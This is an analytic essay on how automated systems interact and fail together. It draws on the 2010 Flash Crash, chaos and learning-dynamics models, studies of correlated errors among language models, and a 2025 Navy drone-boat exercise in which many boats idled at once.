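Shares took longer to recover. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved sharply, and some firms withdrew altogether. That left almost no buyers when orders arrived from ordinary investors, including automatic orders to sell if a price fell far enough. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only remaining offers to buy or sell were placeholders that nobody had expected to use.

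A safeguard at the New York Stock Exchange may have made this worse. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, the New York exchange had slowed trading in some shares, but orders for them went to other exchanges that may have had fewer buyers, and the shares kept falling. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture reached one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures began to recover. CME Group had a reason to draw attention away from its own market, but the times support its point that the exchanges did not all slow down together.

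### The dispute over the causes of the crash

Critics soon objected that the official account gave too much weight to a single sale. The futures exchange pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of that day's E-mini volume, and that the company accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The second figure is weak evidence that the selling program played little part, because the program targeted 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume. If volume doubled in a minute, the program would make only 4.5 per cent of the new minute's sales.

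The exchange made a better argument when it pointed out that more than half of the company's selling took place after 2:45, while prices were rising. The program followed the same rule as it sold during both the fall and the recovery, so its sales alone can't explain the fall.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records identifying the account behind every E-mini trade to examine the role of high-frequency traders. In the 2014 version, they concluded that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by trading ahead of slower participants. High-frequency traders tended to take the last contracts on offer at a given price before slower traders could, so the slower traders had to accept a worse price.

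In the later journal version, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the relation between price changes and high-frequency traders' holdings was the same during the crash as on the three previous days. The relation did change for slower intermediaries, whom they call market makers. The finding on high-frequency traders is consistent with an interaction effect, since fast programs could follow their usual rules and still add to an unusual fall. But it also means that no one could have predicted the crash from those programs' earlier behaviour.

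The study also provides evidence for a simpler explanation. The mutual fund company was selling 75,000 contracts, while high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 net. The sale may have been too large for them to absorb, so the price had to fall until other buyers appeared. In the loop model, a steady push *d* with a gain *g* below one eventually produces a total effect of *d* / (1 − *g*). A push of 5 with a gain of 0.5 therefore has the same effect as a push of 1 with a gain of 0.9. Much of the dispute is about whether the fall is better described as a large push with a low gain or a small push with a high gain.

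The agreement between this study and the official account is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of the study, and some of its authors had worked for the CFTC.

Other researchers question the details. The data company Nanex argues that the mutual fund company's program always waited for a buyer to accept its asking price, which would make it less disruptive. But Menkveld and Yueshen, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that about half of its orders were for immediate sale. Another group reported that a measure of one-sided trading was unusually high in the hours before the crash, which would have served as a warning. Andersen and Bondarenko later found that the measure had been higher on at least 71 earlier days, so it would have given many false alarms.

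Other signs of strain appeared before the large sale began. Slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented that May list an increase in the New York Stock Exchange's automatic slowdowns between 2:00 and 2:30. Some analysts also point to delays in the exchange's price data. Some prices reached other traders up to five minutes late, with time stamps that made them look current. A program could have corrected for the delay if the time stamps had shown it.

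In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader. His software had placed large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel, to make selling interest look greater than it was. On the day of the crash, these orders came to about $200 million, and he changed or replaced them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The CFTC considered him "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance between buy and sell orders. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders, but his plea does not establish how far prices would have fallen without him.

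The day after the official account appeared, a CFTC commissioner said that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*), which still seems right. A large sale met a nervous market with few buyers, and automated reactions probably deepened the fall. The rapid recovery after a five-second pause suggests that much of the fall came from traders reacting to one another, since no news about the companies could explain it. But the pause also gave new buyers time to arrive, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of the causes to test how much it contributed.

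### What carries over to a military network

Military machines can also react to each other quickly, and the result can be a spiral like the one on Amazon, with radio power rising instead of prices. Suppose two command vehicles use the same radio frequency for separate links, and each radio raises its power until its signal stands out from the other's interference. When the vehicles are far apart, each radio needs half the other's power. Each round of reactions multiplies a rise in power by 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so both radios settle. Moving one vehicle close to the other is enough to start a spiral, because each radio then needs 1.2 times the other's power. Each round now multiplies a rise by 1.44, and both radios reach maximum power within seconds, which drains their batteries and makes them easier for an enemy to find.

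None of the military accidents described so far is as clear an example of a feedback loop between machines as the Amazon prices. The 2003 shootdown of the US Navy F/A-18 comes closest, if Central Command's account is right, but people were part of that loop.

A market also has a common price that every trading program can read and every trade can move, so thousands of programs with no direct links can affect one another at once. Most systems in a networked force share no such number, so a loop needs a particular chain of links, such as radar to classifier to launcher and back to radar. Accidental loops should be rarer as a result, but they may be harder to find. Regulators could reconstruct the crash from a record of every trade, while a military loop might leave traces in the logs of several systems whose clocks don't match. The nearest equivalents to a common price are a shared track picture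 and a crowded radio frequency, so they are good places to look for loops first.

Many military loops include a physical step that slows them down. An interceptor that needs a minute to reach its target allows about one round a minute. At the Amazon gain of 1.27, a disturbance in such a loop takes about ten minutes to grow tenfold, which may give an operator time to notice. Loops made only of messages, labels or radio signals can run at ten rounds a second, and the same growth then takes about one second. Continuous trading also shows firms how their programs behave together on ordinary days, though this didn't prevent the crash. Armed forces don't fight continuously, so a force may not see all its systems working together at full intensity until a war begins.

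The line of cars is a closer model than the market in these respects, since it consists of heavy machines with sensors, delays and limited brakes, each reacting to its neighbours. But every car in the eight-car test had a person ready to take over, and all seven followers were identical. A military column might have no one aboard and mix vehicles from several manufacturers.

The greatest difference is that military losses cannot be undone. After the crash, exchanges cancelled trades made at prices more than 60 per cent away from earlier ones, and the market as a whole soon recovered. A five-second halt, which did the futures market little harm, would let an attack drone flying at 50 metres a second come 250 metres closer. A military loop can therefore do serious harm even if it does not run away. With a gain of 0.8, the coastal base's launches always die out eventually, but on average the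 base fires two interceptors at the real drone and eight at its own interceptors.

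## What chaos theory and complexity theory can show

The two Amazon prices were easy to predict once Eisen had worked out the sellers' rules. Some loops with equally simple, deterministic rules can't be predicted far ahead, because tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. This behaviour is called chaos. People also use "chaos" loosely for almost any surprise, which can lead them to the wrong remedy.

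### Four reasons a result can be unpredictable

Suppose the coastal base runs the same exercise twice. The attacking drones follow the same routes both times, but the base launches five interceptors the first time and nine the second.

Radar noise or a gust of wind may explain why two runs differ. Such influences are effectively random, so nobody can predict a single run exactly. But repeated runs show how often each result occurs, which may be all a planner needs.

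The base's systems may instead be chaotic. Two runs with exactly the same start would then produce the same result, but a drone that arrived a millisecond late could change the number of launches. More precise measurements would improve the forecast only a little.

The two runs may instead have used different settings. There are so many combinations of settings that testers have tried only a few, and the system may behave quite regularly under each one. More tests would help in this case, as would a proof that covers many combinations at once.

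Finally, the manufacturer may have updated the interceptors' software without telling the base. The result then surprises the operators but not the manufacturer, who might be able to explain it over the phone.

Engineers can use a simulator to tell some of these explanations apart. If they restore exactly the same starting state and the results still differ, something random is affecting the results. If an exact replay gives the same result but a tiny change to the starting state gives a very different one, the system is sensitive to its starting state, and chaos is one possible cause.

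The military accidents described so far can be explained without chaos. The drone boat that capsized its towboat, for instance, probably followed a simple spacing rule in a situation that nobody had tested.

### An error that doubles at every step

The standard example of chaos is the logistic map, a simple model of how an animal population changes from year to year:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *r* · *x*(*t*) · (1 − *x*(*t*))

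Here *x* is the population as a share of its maximum, between 0 and 1, and *r* sets how fast it grows. When *r* is 4, two runs that start one millionth apart develop as follows:

| Step | First run | Second run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.04342 | 0.04297 | 0.00045 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

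After 20 steps, the difference is almost as large as the whole range, and the first run no longer helps to predict the second. Yet repeating the calculation from exactly 0.3 reproduces the first run.

The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast such differences grow. At each step, the rule multiplies a very small error by its slope *f*′(*x*), which for this map is 4 − 8*x*. The exponent λ is the average of the logarithms of these multipliers, ignoring their signs, over a long run of *n* steps:

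λ = (1/*n*) · (ln|*f*′(*x*₀)| + ln|*f*′(*x*₁)| + … + ln|*f*′(*x*ₙ₋₁)|)

An error of size δ then grows roughly as δe^(λ*t*). For the logistic map at *r* = 4, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69, so errors double at each step on average. As *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains, an error reaches size one after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. For an error of one millionth, this is 13.8/0.69, or about 20 steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten steps.

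Each multiplier is a loop gain that changes from step to step. The first run passes through 0.5376 at step 2, where the gain has a magnitude of only about 0.3, so the error briefly shrinks. For this reason, *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) warns against relying on the exponent alone. The exponent is an average for infinitesimal errors over infinite time, and a real error may grow much faster over a short period, such as a ten-minute air attack.

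A positive exponent is also not enough for chaos. Two slightly different Amazon prices would have moved apart exponentially, but the gap would have been easy to calculate. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes chaotic systems as combining stretching in some directions with contraction in others, so they stay within bounds without ever repeating. The logistic map stays within bounds by folding its range in half, so that 0.1 and 0.9 both lead to 0.36.

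Some predictions are still possible in a chaotic system. At *r* = 4, *x* spends about a quarter of its time below 0.15, from almost any starting value. A forecaster who cannot predict the value at step 50 can therefore still estimate the probability that it will be below 0.15.

The same rule can also behave regularly at other values of *r*. At 2.8, *x* settles at 0.643. At 3.2, it alternates between 0.513 and 0.799 indefinitely. The change from one value to two happens abruptly when *r* passes 3. Mathematicians call this a bifurcation, and physicists call a similarly abrupt change in a system of many parts a phase transition. A phase transition need not lead to chaos, but tests on one side of the threshold are a poor guide to behavior on the other.

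### Programs that adapt to one another

Programs that learn from each other can be hard to predict because each adjusts to others that are also adjusting. Suppose a radio and an enemy jammer can each use one of two frequencies. The jammer does best on the same frequency as the radio, and the radio does best on the other one, so one of them can always do better by switching.

In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) analysed every kind of game with two players and two actions each. They found that learning does not settle when the best responses form a cycle, as with the radio and jammer, and the players adapt quickly. The players' choices then either cycle regularly or, even in games this simple, become mildly chaotic. In games without such a cycle, quick learners settle on a stable pair of actions.

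Most of this work uses a model of learning called experience-weighted attraction. Each player keeps a score *Q* for every action and updates it after each round:

*Q*(*t* + 1) = (1 − α) · *Q*(*t*) + payoff

The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β*Q*). The number α is the share of the old score that the player forgets each round, and β sets how strongly the player favours high scores. The payoff is what the action would have earned on average against the other players' current strategies.

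The ratio α/β matters most. Suppose one action always pays 1 more than another. Its lead in the player's scores grows until forgetting removes as much of the lead each round as the payoff adds, which happens at a lead of 1/α. The player then chooses the better action e^(β/α) times as often as the other. With β at 0.05 and α at 0.01, that is 148 times as often. If α rises to 0.05, it is 2.7 times. Players who forget quickly therefore favor the better action less strongly, so they react less to one another.

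Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found in 2002 that two players learning rock-paper-scissors could behave chaotically under a related rule. In 2013, Galla and Farmer extended the question to two-player games with many actions and random payoffs. Players with long memories tended to cycle or behave chaotically when one player's gain was often the other's loss. When their interests were mostly aligned, they settled on one of many stable outcomes.

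In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) then asked what happens as the number of players grows. They gave each player a random payoff for every combination of the players' actions, and kept these payoffs fixed while the players learned. In simulations with three players and 20 actions each, the probability of a given action sometimes varied by a factor of 10^20 during a single run. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so a short test could mistake a stable system for a chaotic one.

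Sanders and colleagues could not simulate much larger games, because a game with ten players and ten actions each needs a hundred billion payoffs. They instead used methods from statistical physics to calculate where learning stops settling on a single outcome, in the limit of very many actions. The stable region shrank as they added players and appeared to vanish as the number of players went to infinity. In games whose payoffs add up to zero, two players behaved chaotically only as α/β approached zero, but larger groups did so over a range of values.

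This result is strong but applies to a very particular kind of game, in which the players learn without noise and know what every action would have earned them. Each player's payoff also depends on every other player's action, which is unlikely in a force where a minehunting boat may never interact with a medical drone.

Friendly systems also have mostly common goals, which in this model lead to many possible stable outcomes rather than chaos. For example, two drone fleets that learn to avoid collisions might settle on different rules, one passing on the left and the other on the right. Each fleet would be predictable on its own, but drones from the two fleets would collide when they met. Chaos is more likely between opponents, such as the radio and the jammer.

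### Many drones and two channels

A simpler model shows how a larger population can turn a stable system into an unstable one. Suppose a group of drones shares two equally good radio channels, and each drone gradually favours the one that was less crowded in the last round. Let *x* be the share of drones on channel 1. A common learning rule, multiplicative weights, gives:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*) · e^(*a*(*x* − *b*)))

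Here *x* on the right is the current share, *b* is the share that would balance the channels (in this case one half), and *a* is the number of drones multiplied by how strongly each one reacts. Near the balance point, this rule has a loop gain of 1 − *a* · *b*(1 − *b*). *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) gives the resulting stability condition that *a* must not exceed 2/(*b*(1 − *b*)). For two equal channels, the limit is 8.

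If each drone has a reaction strength of 0.02, the limit is 400 drones. With 300 drones, *a* is 6. If 60 per cent of them start on channel 1, the share on that channel goes to 45, 52 and 49 per cent and soon settles at half. With 600 drones running the same software and the same starting share, *a* is 12, and the share goes to 31, 81, 9 and 93 per cent. It then alternates between about 7 and 93 per cent, so nearly all the drones crowd onto one channel and then onto the other.

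The average share is still one half, so daily totals would show both channels as equally busy. Metaxas and Sapsis note that the long-run average converges to the balance point in this model even when the shares move chaotically, as they can in some games when *a* is large enough. Testers therefore need to record the load on each channel round by round.

Letting the drones adjust how strongly they react might not prevent chaos. Such methods had helped in small games, but *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) proved that they do not generally remove chaos in large populations. In the paper's model, so many agents choose between two routes that each agent has a negligible effect. The agents react strongly when the two routes have performed about equally well in the past, and more cautiously when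 one has been clearly better.

The proof concerns Li–Yorke chaos, which means that there is an uncountably infinite set of starting points where the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together and then move apart again, infinitely often. For a fixed rule with one variable, finding a cycle of length three is enough to prove this. But here the rule changes with experience, so Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues instead matched starting points to infinite sequences of zeros and ones, and showed that the paths differ in the way the sequences do.

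The result is rigorous but reveals less about typical behaviour than the paper's title suggests. An uncountable set of starting points can be so thin that a randomly chosen point almost never belongs to it. The logistic map at *r* = 3.83, for example, has Li–Yorke chaos, but from almost every starting point it soon settles into repeating the same three values. The theorem also applies only to agents whose reaction strength stays above a fixed minimum, so it does not rule out a scheme that reduces reactions towards zero.

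Metaxas and Sapsis extended the model to agents that react to the risk of a rare disaster on one of the routes. The agents share a belief *q* about this risk, and update it each round:

*q*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *k*) · *q*(*t*) + *k* · (*p*₀ + *p*₁*x*(*t*))

When *k* is small, the belief changes slowly. Perceived risk rises with the share *x* of agents on the route, and a higher belief then drives agents away, so the belief adds another feedback loop.

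They explored this model mostly by numerical calculation and found regular cycles, chaos and stable balance, sometimes with the same settings. The starting point then determines whether the population settles, so a successful trial from one starting point would not show that the system is safe when it starts from another. Adding the belief does not always make things worse, since at very high learning rates the extended model follows a regular cycle, unlike the version without the belief.

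Metaxas and Sapsis cite earlier work in which memory loss prevented chaos in these games under certain conditions, and Sanders and colleagues found a single stable outcome when α/β was large. But Pangallo and colleagues found that players that forget may end up choosing almost at random, far from the best strategy. A commander facing a jammer may want a radio that chooses its frequency at random, but would not want an interceptor that chooses its target that way.

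### Connections can matter more than numbers

In a real force, most machines affect only a few others. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) studies learning when each agent's payoff depends only on its neighbours in a network. The agents choose each action with probability proportional to e^(payoff/*T*), where *T* is the exploration rate. A high *T* makes the choices more random, much as a high α/β does in the other model.

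They proved that learning converges to a single stable outcome if every agent's exploration rate satisfies:

*T* > δ · (number of neighbours)

Here δ is the most that the agent's payoff from any given action can change when one neighbour changes its action. The total number of agents does not appear.

Suppose δ is 1. If the agents form a ring, each has two neighbours, so any *T* above 2 is enough, however many agents there are. If a thousand agents all affect one another, each has 999 neighbours, and the condition requires a *T* above 999. At that rate, an agent would choose an action whose reward was 1 higher only 1.001 times as often as the alternative, which is close to choosing at random. At a *T* of 2, it would choose the better action 1.65 times as often, so even the ring's guarantee requires fairly indecisive agents.

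The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still settle. Hussain and colleagues also give tighter conditions for some networks. If every pair of neighbours plays a game in which one's gain is exactly the other's loss, any exploration rate above zero is enough for the network to settle.

The result from Hussain and colleagues seems to contradict the chaos that Sanders and colleagues found among three or more players whose payoffs add up to zero. But Hussain and colleagues add up separate payoffs from each pair of players, while Sanders and colleagues assign payoffs to whole combinations of actions. Both kinds of interaction exist in a military network. Two drones avoiding each other interact as a pair, but three systems interact as a group when they share a radio link that can carry any two of their data feeds but not all three. Engineers therefore cannot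 rely on the result for pairs without checking what the systems share.

### May's stability condition

The ecologist Robert May derived a similar limit in 1972 for systems whose parts do not learn at all. Many ecologists had believed that richer ecosystems were more stable. May considered a system near equilibrium in which each part would return to normal if left alone, and then added random links between the parts. For a large system, he found that small disturbances die out only if:

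σ√(*SC*) < 1

Here *S* is the number of parts, *C* is the connectance (the share of possible links that exist), and σ is the typical strength of a link relative to the rate at which each part recovers by itself.

With 100 parts and a connectance of 0.1, √(*SC*) is √10, or 3.16, so σ must stay below 0.32. Quadrupling the number of parts to 400 at the same connectance doubles √(*SC*) to 6.32 and halves the limit on σ to 0.16.

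If σ is 0.3, the limit is about 111 parts. A system with 100 parts would usually be stable, and one with 120 would usually not be. This change is more abrupt in larger systems, so it is another example of a phase transition. Testing the parts in pairs would not reveal the instability, because a disturbance in two parts joined by links of strength 0.3 shrinks at no less than 70 per cent of the rate for a single part.

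The number of parts matters here because, at constant connectance, each part has more links as the system grows. If each part instead keeps about ten links, the connectance of the 400-part system falls to 0.025, and the limit on σ stays at 0.32. This agrees with Hussain and colleagues' result for learning agents, although the mathematics is different.

May's condition assumes that links are random and that positive and negative effects are equally common. In a crowded radio band, nearly every effect has the same sign, because each transmitter makes the others raise their power. If each part has ten such links of strength 0.3, their effects add up to 3, which is above the stability limit of 1. May's formula gives only 0.95, so an unstable network would appear stable.

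It can also be too pessimistic. Suppose two systems affect each other with a strength of 1.5. If each pushes the other in the same direction, a disturbance grows. If the first pushes the second up and the second pushes the first down, as prey and predators do, the disturbance swings back and forth but dies out. Ecosystems contain many such links, which helps explain how large ones can be stable. Delays can undo this stabilizing effect, as they did for the drone with old position reports.

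The condition shows only whether small disturbances grow. A system that fails it may move to a new equilibrium, cycle or become chaotic. Engineers could not simply insert values for *S*, *C* and σ for a military network, because the strength of a link between a classifier and a launcher changes with the situation. The condition is more useful as a warning against assuming that a network that works with 100 machines will work with 400.

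### Do fielded systems behave like these models?

Most results on adaptive agents assume the agents learn after every round. Fielded narrow systems are often frozen, meaning engineers train them beforehand and their software doesn't change during a mission. If a force updates them overnight, as Shield AI expects for the Air Force's drone jets, they get at most one round of learning a night. Even if differences between systems doubled with every update, a difference of one millionth of the possible range would take about 20 nights to grow to the full range. Engineers would have time to notice the growth, unlike the operator of a loop that runs ten times a second.

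But freezing the software does not rule out chaos. The logistic map can behave chaotically even though its rule never changes. Frozen systems can also behave differently together than alone. *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation* (Li, Huo and Johnson, 2026) describes an experiment that connected two identical copies of GPT-2, a small, old language model, without changing either copy's parameters. When one copy received the other's messages, about 25 per cent of its outputs fell into a particular category defined by the researchers' software, compared with about 4 per cent for a copy running alone.

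This is an interaction effect without learning, but it is not evidence of chaos. Pre-recorded messages from a third copy had about the same effect as live ones, so the effect did not require a feedback loop. GPT-2 is far weaker than current language models, and Li and colleagues did not test any military system.

As of early 2025, apparently nobody had observed chaos in a frontier AI system. The closest result since then is in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026). A language model normally adds one token, a word or part of a word, to the text at each step. Jones instead fed back a weighted average of all the possible tokens and kept the rest of the input fixed. This turned the model into a map like the logistic map, but with hundreds of variables.

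Jones found positive Lyapunov exponents in models from three families, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. For the smallest model, 30 per cent of the settings in one region met his test for chaos. He also ran loops twice, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters tiny rounding errors. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but in only 7 of 192 loops that had settled into a repeating pattern. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) also distinguishes conditions in which rounding errors make a language model extremely sensitive from those in which its output stays exactly the same.

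This is good evidence that a trained network can be chaotic while its parameters stay fixed, but it comes from a single-author preprint on openly available models, not the strongest of 2026. Jones says that ordinary text generation is a different system, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* states that nobody has yet measured the corresponding exponent for it.

Groups of language models show a weaker kind of sensitivity. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five models discuss policy questions for 20 rounds. In a controlled set-up, exact reruns gave identical results, but small changes of wording that preserved the meaning made the discussions diverge and often changed the final decision.

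They also repeated identical discussions on commercial services, where reruns vary slightly, and measured how quickly the committees' average preferences moved apart. On one health-care question, the growth rate ranged from 0.022 per round for five copies of one model to 0.095 for a mixture of models. At these rates, the differences would grow by factors of about 1.5 and 5 between rounds 3 and 20. Over the same 17 steps, a small enough error in the logistic map would grow by a factor of more than 100,000. Exponential growth is hard to distinguish from steady drift when the increase is this modest and the rounds are so few, and Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved chaos. Giving each model only 3 earlier arguments instead of 15 slowed the drift in all four scenarios they tested.

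No one has yet publicly demonstrated chaos in the ordinary operation of a frontier AI system, let alone in a network of fielded weapons. Near-ties between a system's leading options are a more likely reason for small differences to have large effects in such a network. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) altered a language model's internal values just before it chose a token. When the two leading candidates were nearly tied, alterations at most a tenth as large as those values changed the text within ten tokens in 142 of 3,840 trials. When one candidate was clearly ahead, the text never changed in 2,560 trials, even though some alterations were as large as the values themselves. In a separate test, they followed 15 changed discussions to the end, and three reached a different final decision. They selected these cases and made the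 changes artificially, so the figures do not show how often this happens in normal use.

Narrow systems have near-ties too, such as a track that scores almost exactly 0.9, the threshold at which the coastal base launches an interceptor. Engineers can use the classifier's past scores to estimate how often such tracks will occur. If two tracks in 1,000 score that close to the threshold, an exercise with 500 tracks has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. A little radar noise could then make two runs of the same exercise end differently, even if no error grows exponentially anywhere in the network.

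## Shared faults and cascading failures

A classifier's labels vary from run to run when two labels score almost equally, but when it clearly misclassifies a track, every machine running it will give that track the same wrong label every time. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several units fail at once because they share a fault, an input or a component. In a cascade, one part fails first and overloads or misleads others, which then fail in turn.

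A common-cause failure isn't quite an interaction effect, since each unit would fail even if it were alone. But testing units separately gives little warning of it, because such tests don't measure how often units fail together. Many units stopping at once can also cause problems that a single stopped unit would not.

### What sharing does to the odds

Suppose ten drones each have a 0.01 chance of failing during a mission. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.01^10, or 10^−20. Now suppose a tenth of each drone's failures come from a cause that stops all ten at once. If *p* is the chance that one unit fails, β the share of its failures with a common cause, and *n* the number of units, the chance that all of them fail is about:

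β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*n*

With ten drones, the second term is negligible and the first is 0.1 × 0.01, so all ten fail in about one mission in 1,000. The chance of losing every drone is 1 per cent with one drone, 0.108 per cent with two and 0.1001 per cent with three, and it never falls below 0.1 per cent no matter how many drones the force adds.

Counting failures can miss a shared fault. If ten drones each fail independently on 1 per cent of missions, they would suffer about 100 failures over 1,000 missions, scattered among them. With a shared fault, there could instead be about 90 scattered failures and one mission in which all ten drones fail, which also makes 100. Testing a single drone would give a failure rate of 1 per cent in both cases.

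Many drones can fail at once because they all carry the same classifier, receive the same overnight update or depend on the same outside signal, such as satellite navigation. Ukrainian troops found that Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation, according to Reuters reporting summarised in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* gives the company's estimate that electronic warfare early in the conflict left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent.

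Suppose an enemy jams one mission in ten. Each of ten drones fails 85 per cent of the time on a jammed mission and 1 per cent of the time otherwise, for an average of 9.4 per cent. A planner who treated the failures as independent would expect all ten to fail about once in 19 billion missions. But all ten fail on about 20 per cent of the jammed missions, or about one mission in 50 overall. An enemy that notices this will jam more often, so a force cannot treat β as a fixed property of its equipment.

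### How often different models make the same mistake

Classifiers from different makers should share fewer errors than copies of one classifier, but perhaps more than a buyer would hope. The most extensive recent measurements come from language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten answers to choose from, the models agreed on the wrong answer in 42 per cent of such cases, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

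Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after controlling for company, design and size. A force that buys the best classifier from each of several makers may therefore end up with classifiers whose errors are less independent than if it had bought mediocre ones.

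Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each firm instead ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. The firms' decisions therefore gave applicants far less protection against rejection by all 20 than independent decisions would have. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the models' agreement was error.

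Comparing models' shared errors with random choice can overstate how correlated their failures are, because some wrong answers appeal to almost everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating each wrong answer's appeal from the other models in their sample. Their measure also counts how often two models err on the same question. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and still found more shared failure than chance would produce.

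They then asked which pairs shared the fewest failures. To compare two models, they took answers to open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink them together:

distance = (*C*(*xy*) − min{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}) / max{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}

Here *C* is the compressed size. If each model's text compresses to 100 kilobytes and the two together to 120, the distance is 0.2, because the texts share many patterns. If the two together need 190, it is 0.9. Tieman and Markou removed the part of this distance that came from how often each character appeared. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different fifth. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict shared failure, which averaged 0.141 and 0.139 for the corresponding groups. The preprint's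 results support buying varied systems, but they show only an association among existing models, and even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

Majority voting does not necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 99.6 per cent of the time. The study attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, though weaker models outvoting stronger ones must account for some of it.

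High confidence is also a poor safeguard. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of them wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident. The sample is small, and this part of the study was exploratory.

All these models answered questions in text, which is a very different task from labelling radar tracks or camera images. Unlike them, a classifier whose only labels are "friendly" and "enemy" has just one wrong label for each vehicle, so two classifiers that err on the same vehicle always agree. They probably often would err on the same vehicle, since a half-hidden carrier or a good decoy is hard to identify in any camera image. The two munitions each mislabel 5 per cent of friendly carriers and attack only if both label the vehicle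 an enemy. If their errors are independent, they attack 0.25 per cent of friendly carriers. If they share half their errors, they attack 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.025², or about 2.6 per cent, ten times as many.

### The boats that idled together

In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats in an exercise when some began to reject their inputs. They idled automatically and lay dead in the water, a potential hazard to other vessels. Military personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 27 November 2025, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces the passage. The Daily Upside, summarising the same article, says over a dozen boats idled.

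The boats relied on Lattice, Anduril's software for coordinating unmanned systems. According to the Journal, the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration at once, there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life".

Anduril does not dispute the main facts. According to Chomsky, the company said that several vessels needed a tow because of a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed. It also argued that large exercises join systems built on different assumptions and are the right place to find such problems. This is fair, since it is better to find a shared fault in an exercise than in a war. The company's other replies are less relevant to the May event. It called the reported failures a tiny fraction of its thousands of tests, and its chief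 executive, Brian Schimpf, told Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*, that established contractors would "fight dirty".

A shared cause is almost certain from the numbers alone. Even if each boat independently had a one in ten chance of idling, 13 or more out of 30 would idle in only about two of every million launches. Nobody has publicly explained the cause. Every boat may have carried the same wrong setting, which would be a common-cause failure. Or a control station may have sent orders in a form that the boats correctly rejected, which would be a mismatch between systems. The sailors' mention of the configuration fits either explanation.

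When one boat cannot interpret its orders, idling is safer than acting on a guess, provided the other boats are working. Other vessels can steer round it, and a support vessel can fetch it. Suppose a support vessel needs an hour to tow a boat ashore. Two support vessels would need eight hours to clear sixteen idle boats, and a boat drifting at half a metre a second could travel 14 kilometres in that time. Each idle boat is also an obstacle to every boat still moving. In a separate test that July, a moving drone boat hit a stalled one.

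A tester who cut off orders to one boat and saw it stop would have recorded a success. Finding the hazard required asking what would happen if the whole group stopped in the same stretch of water.

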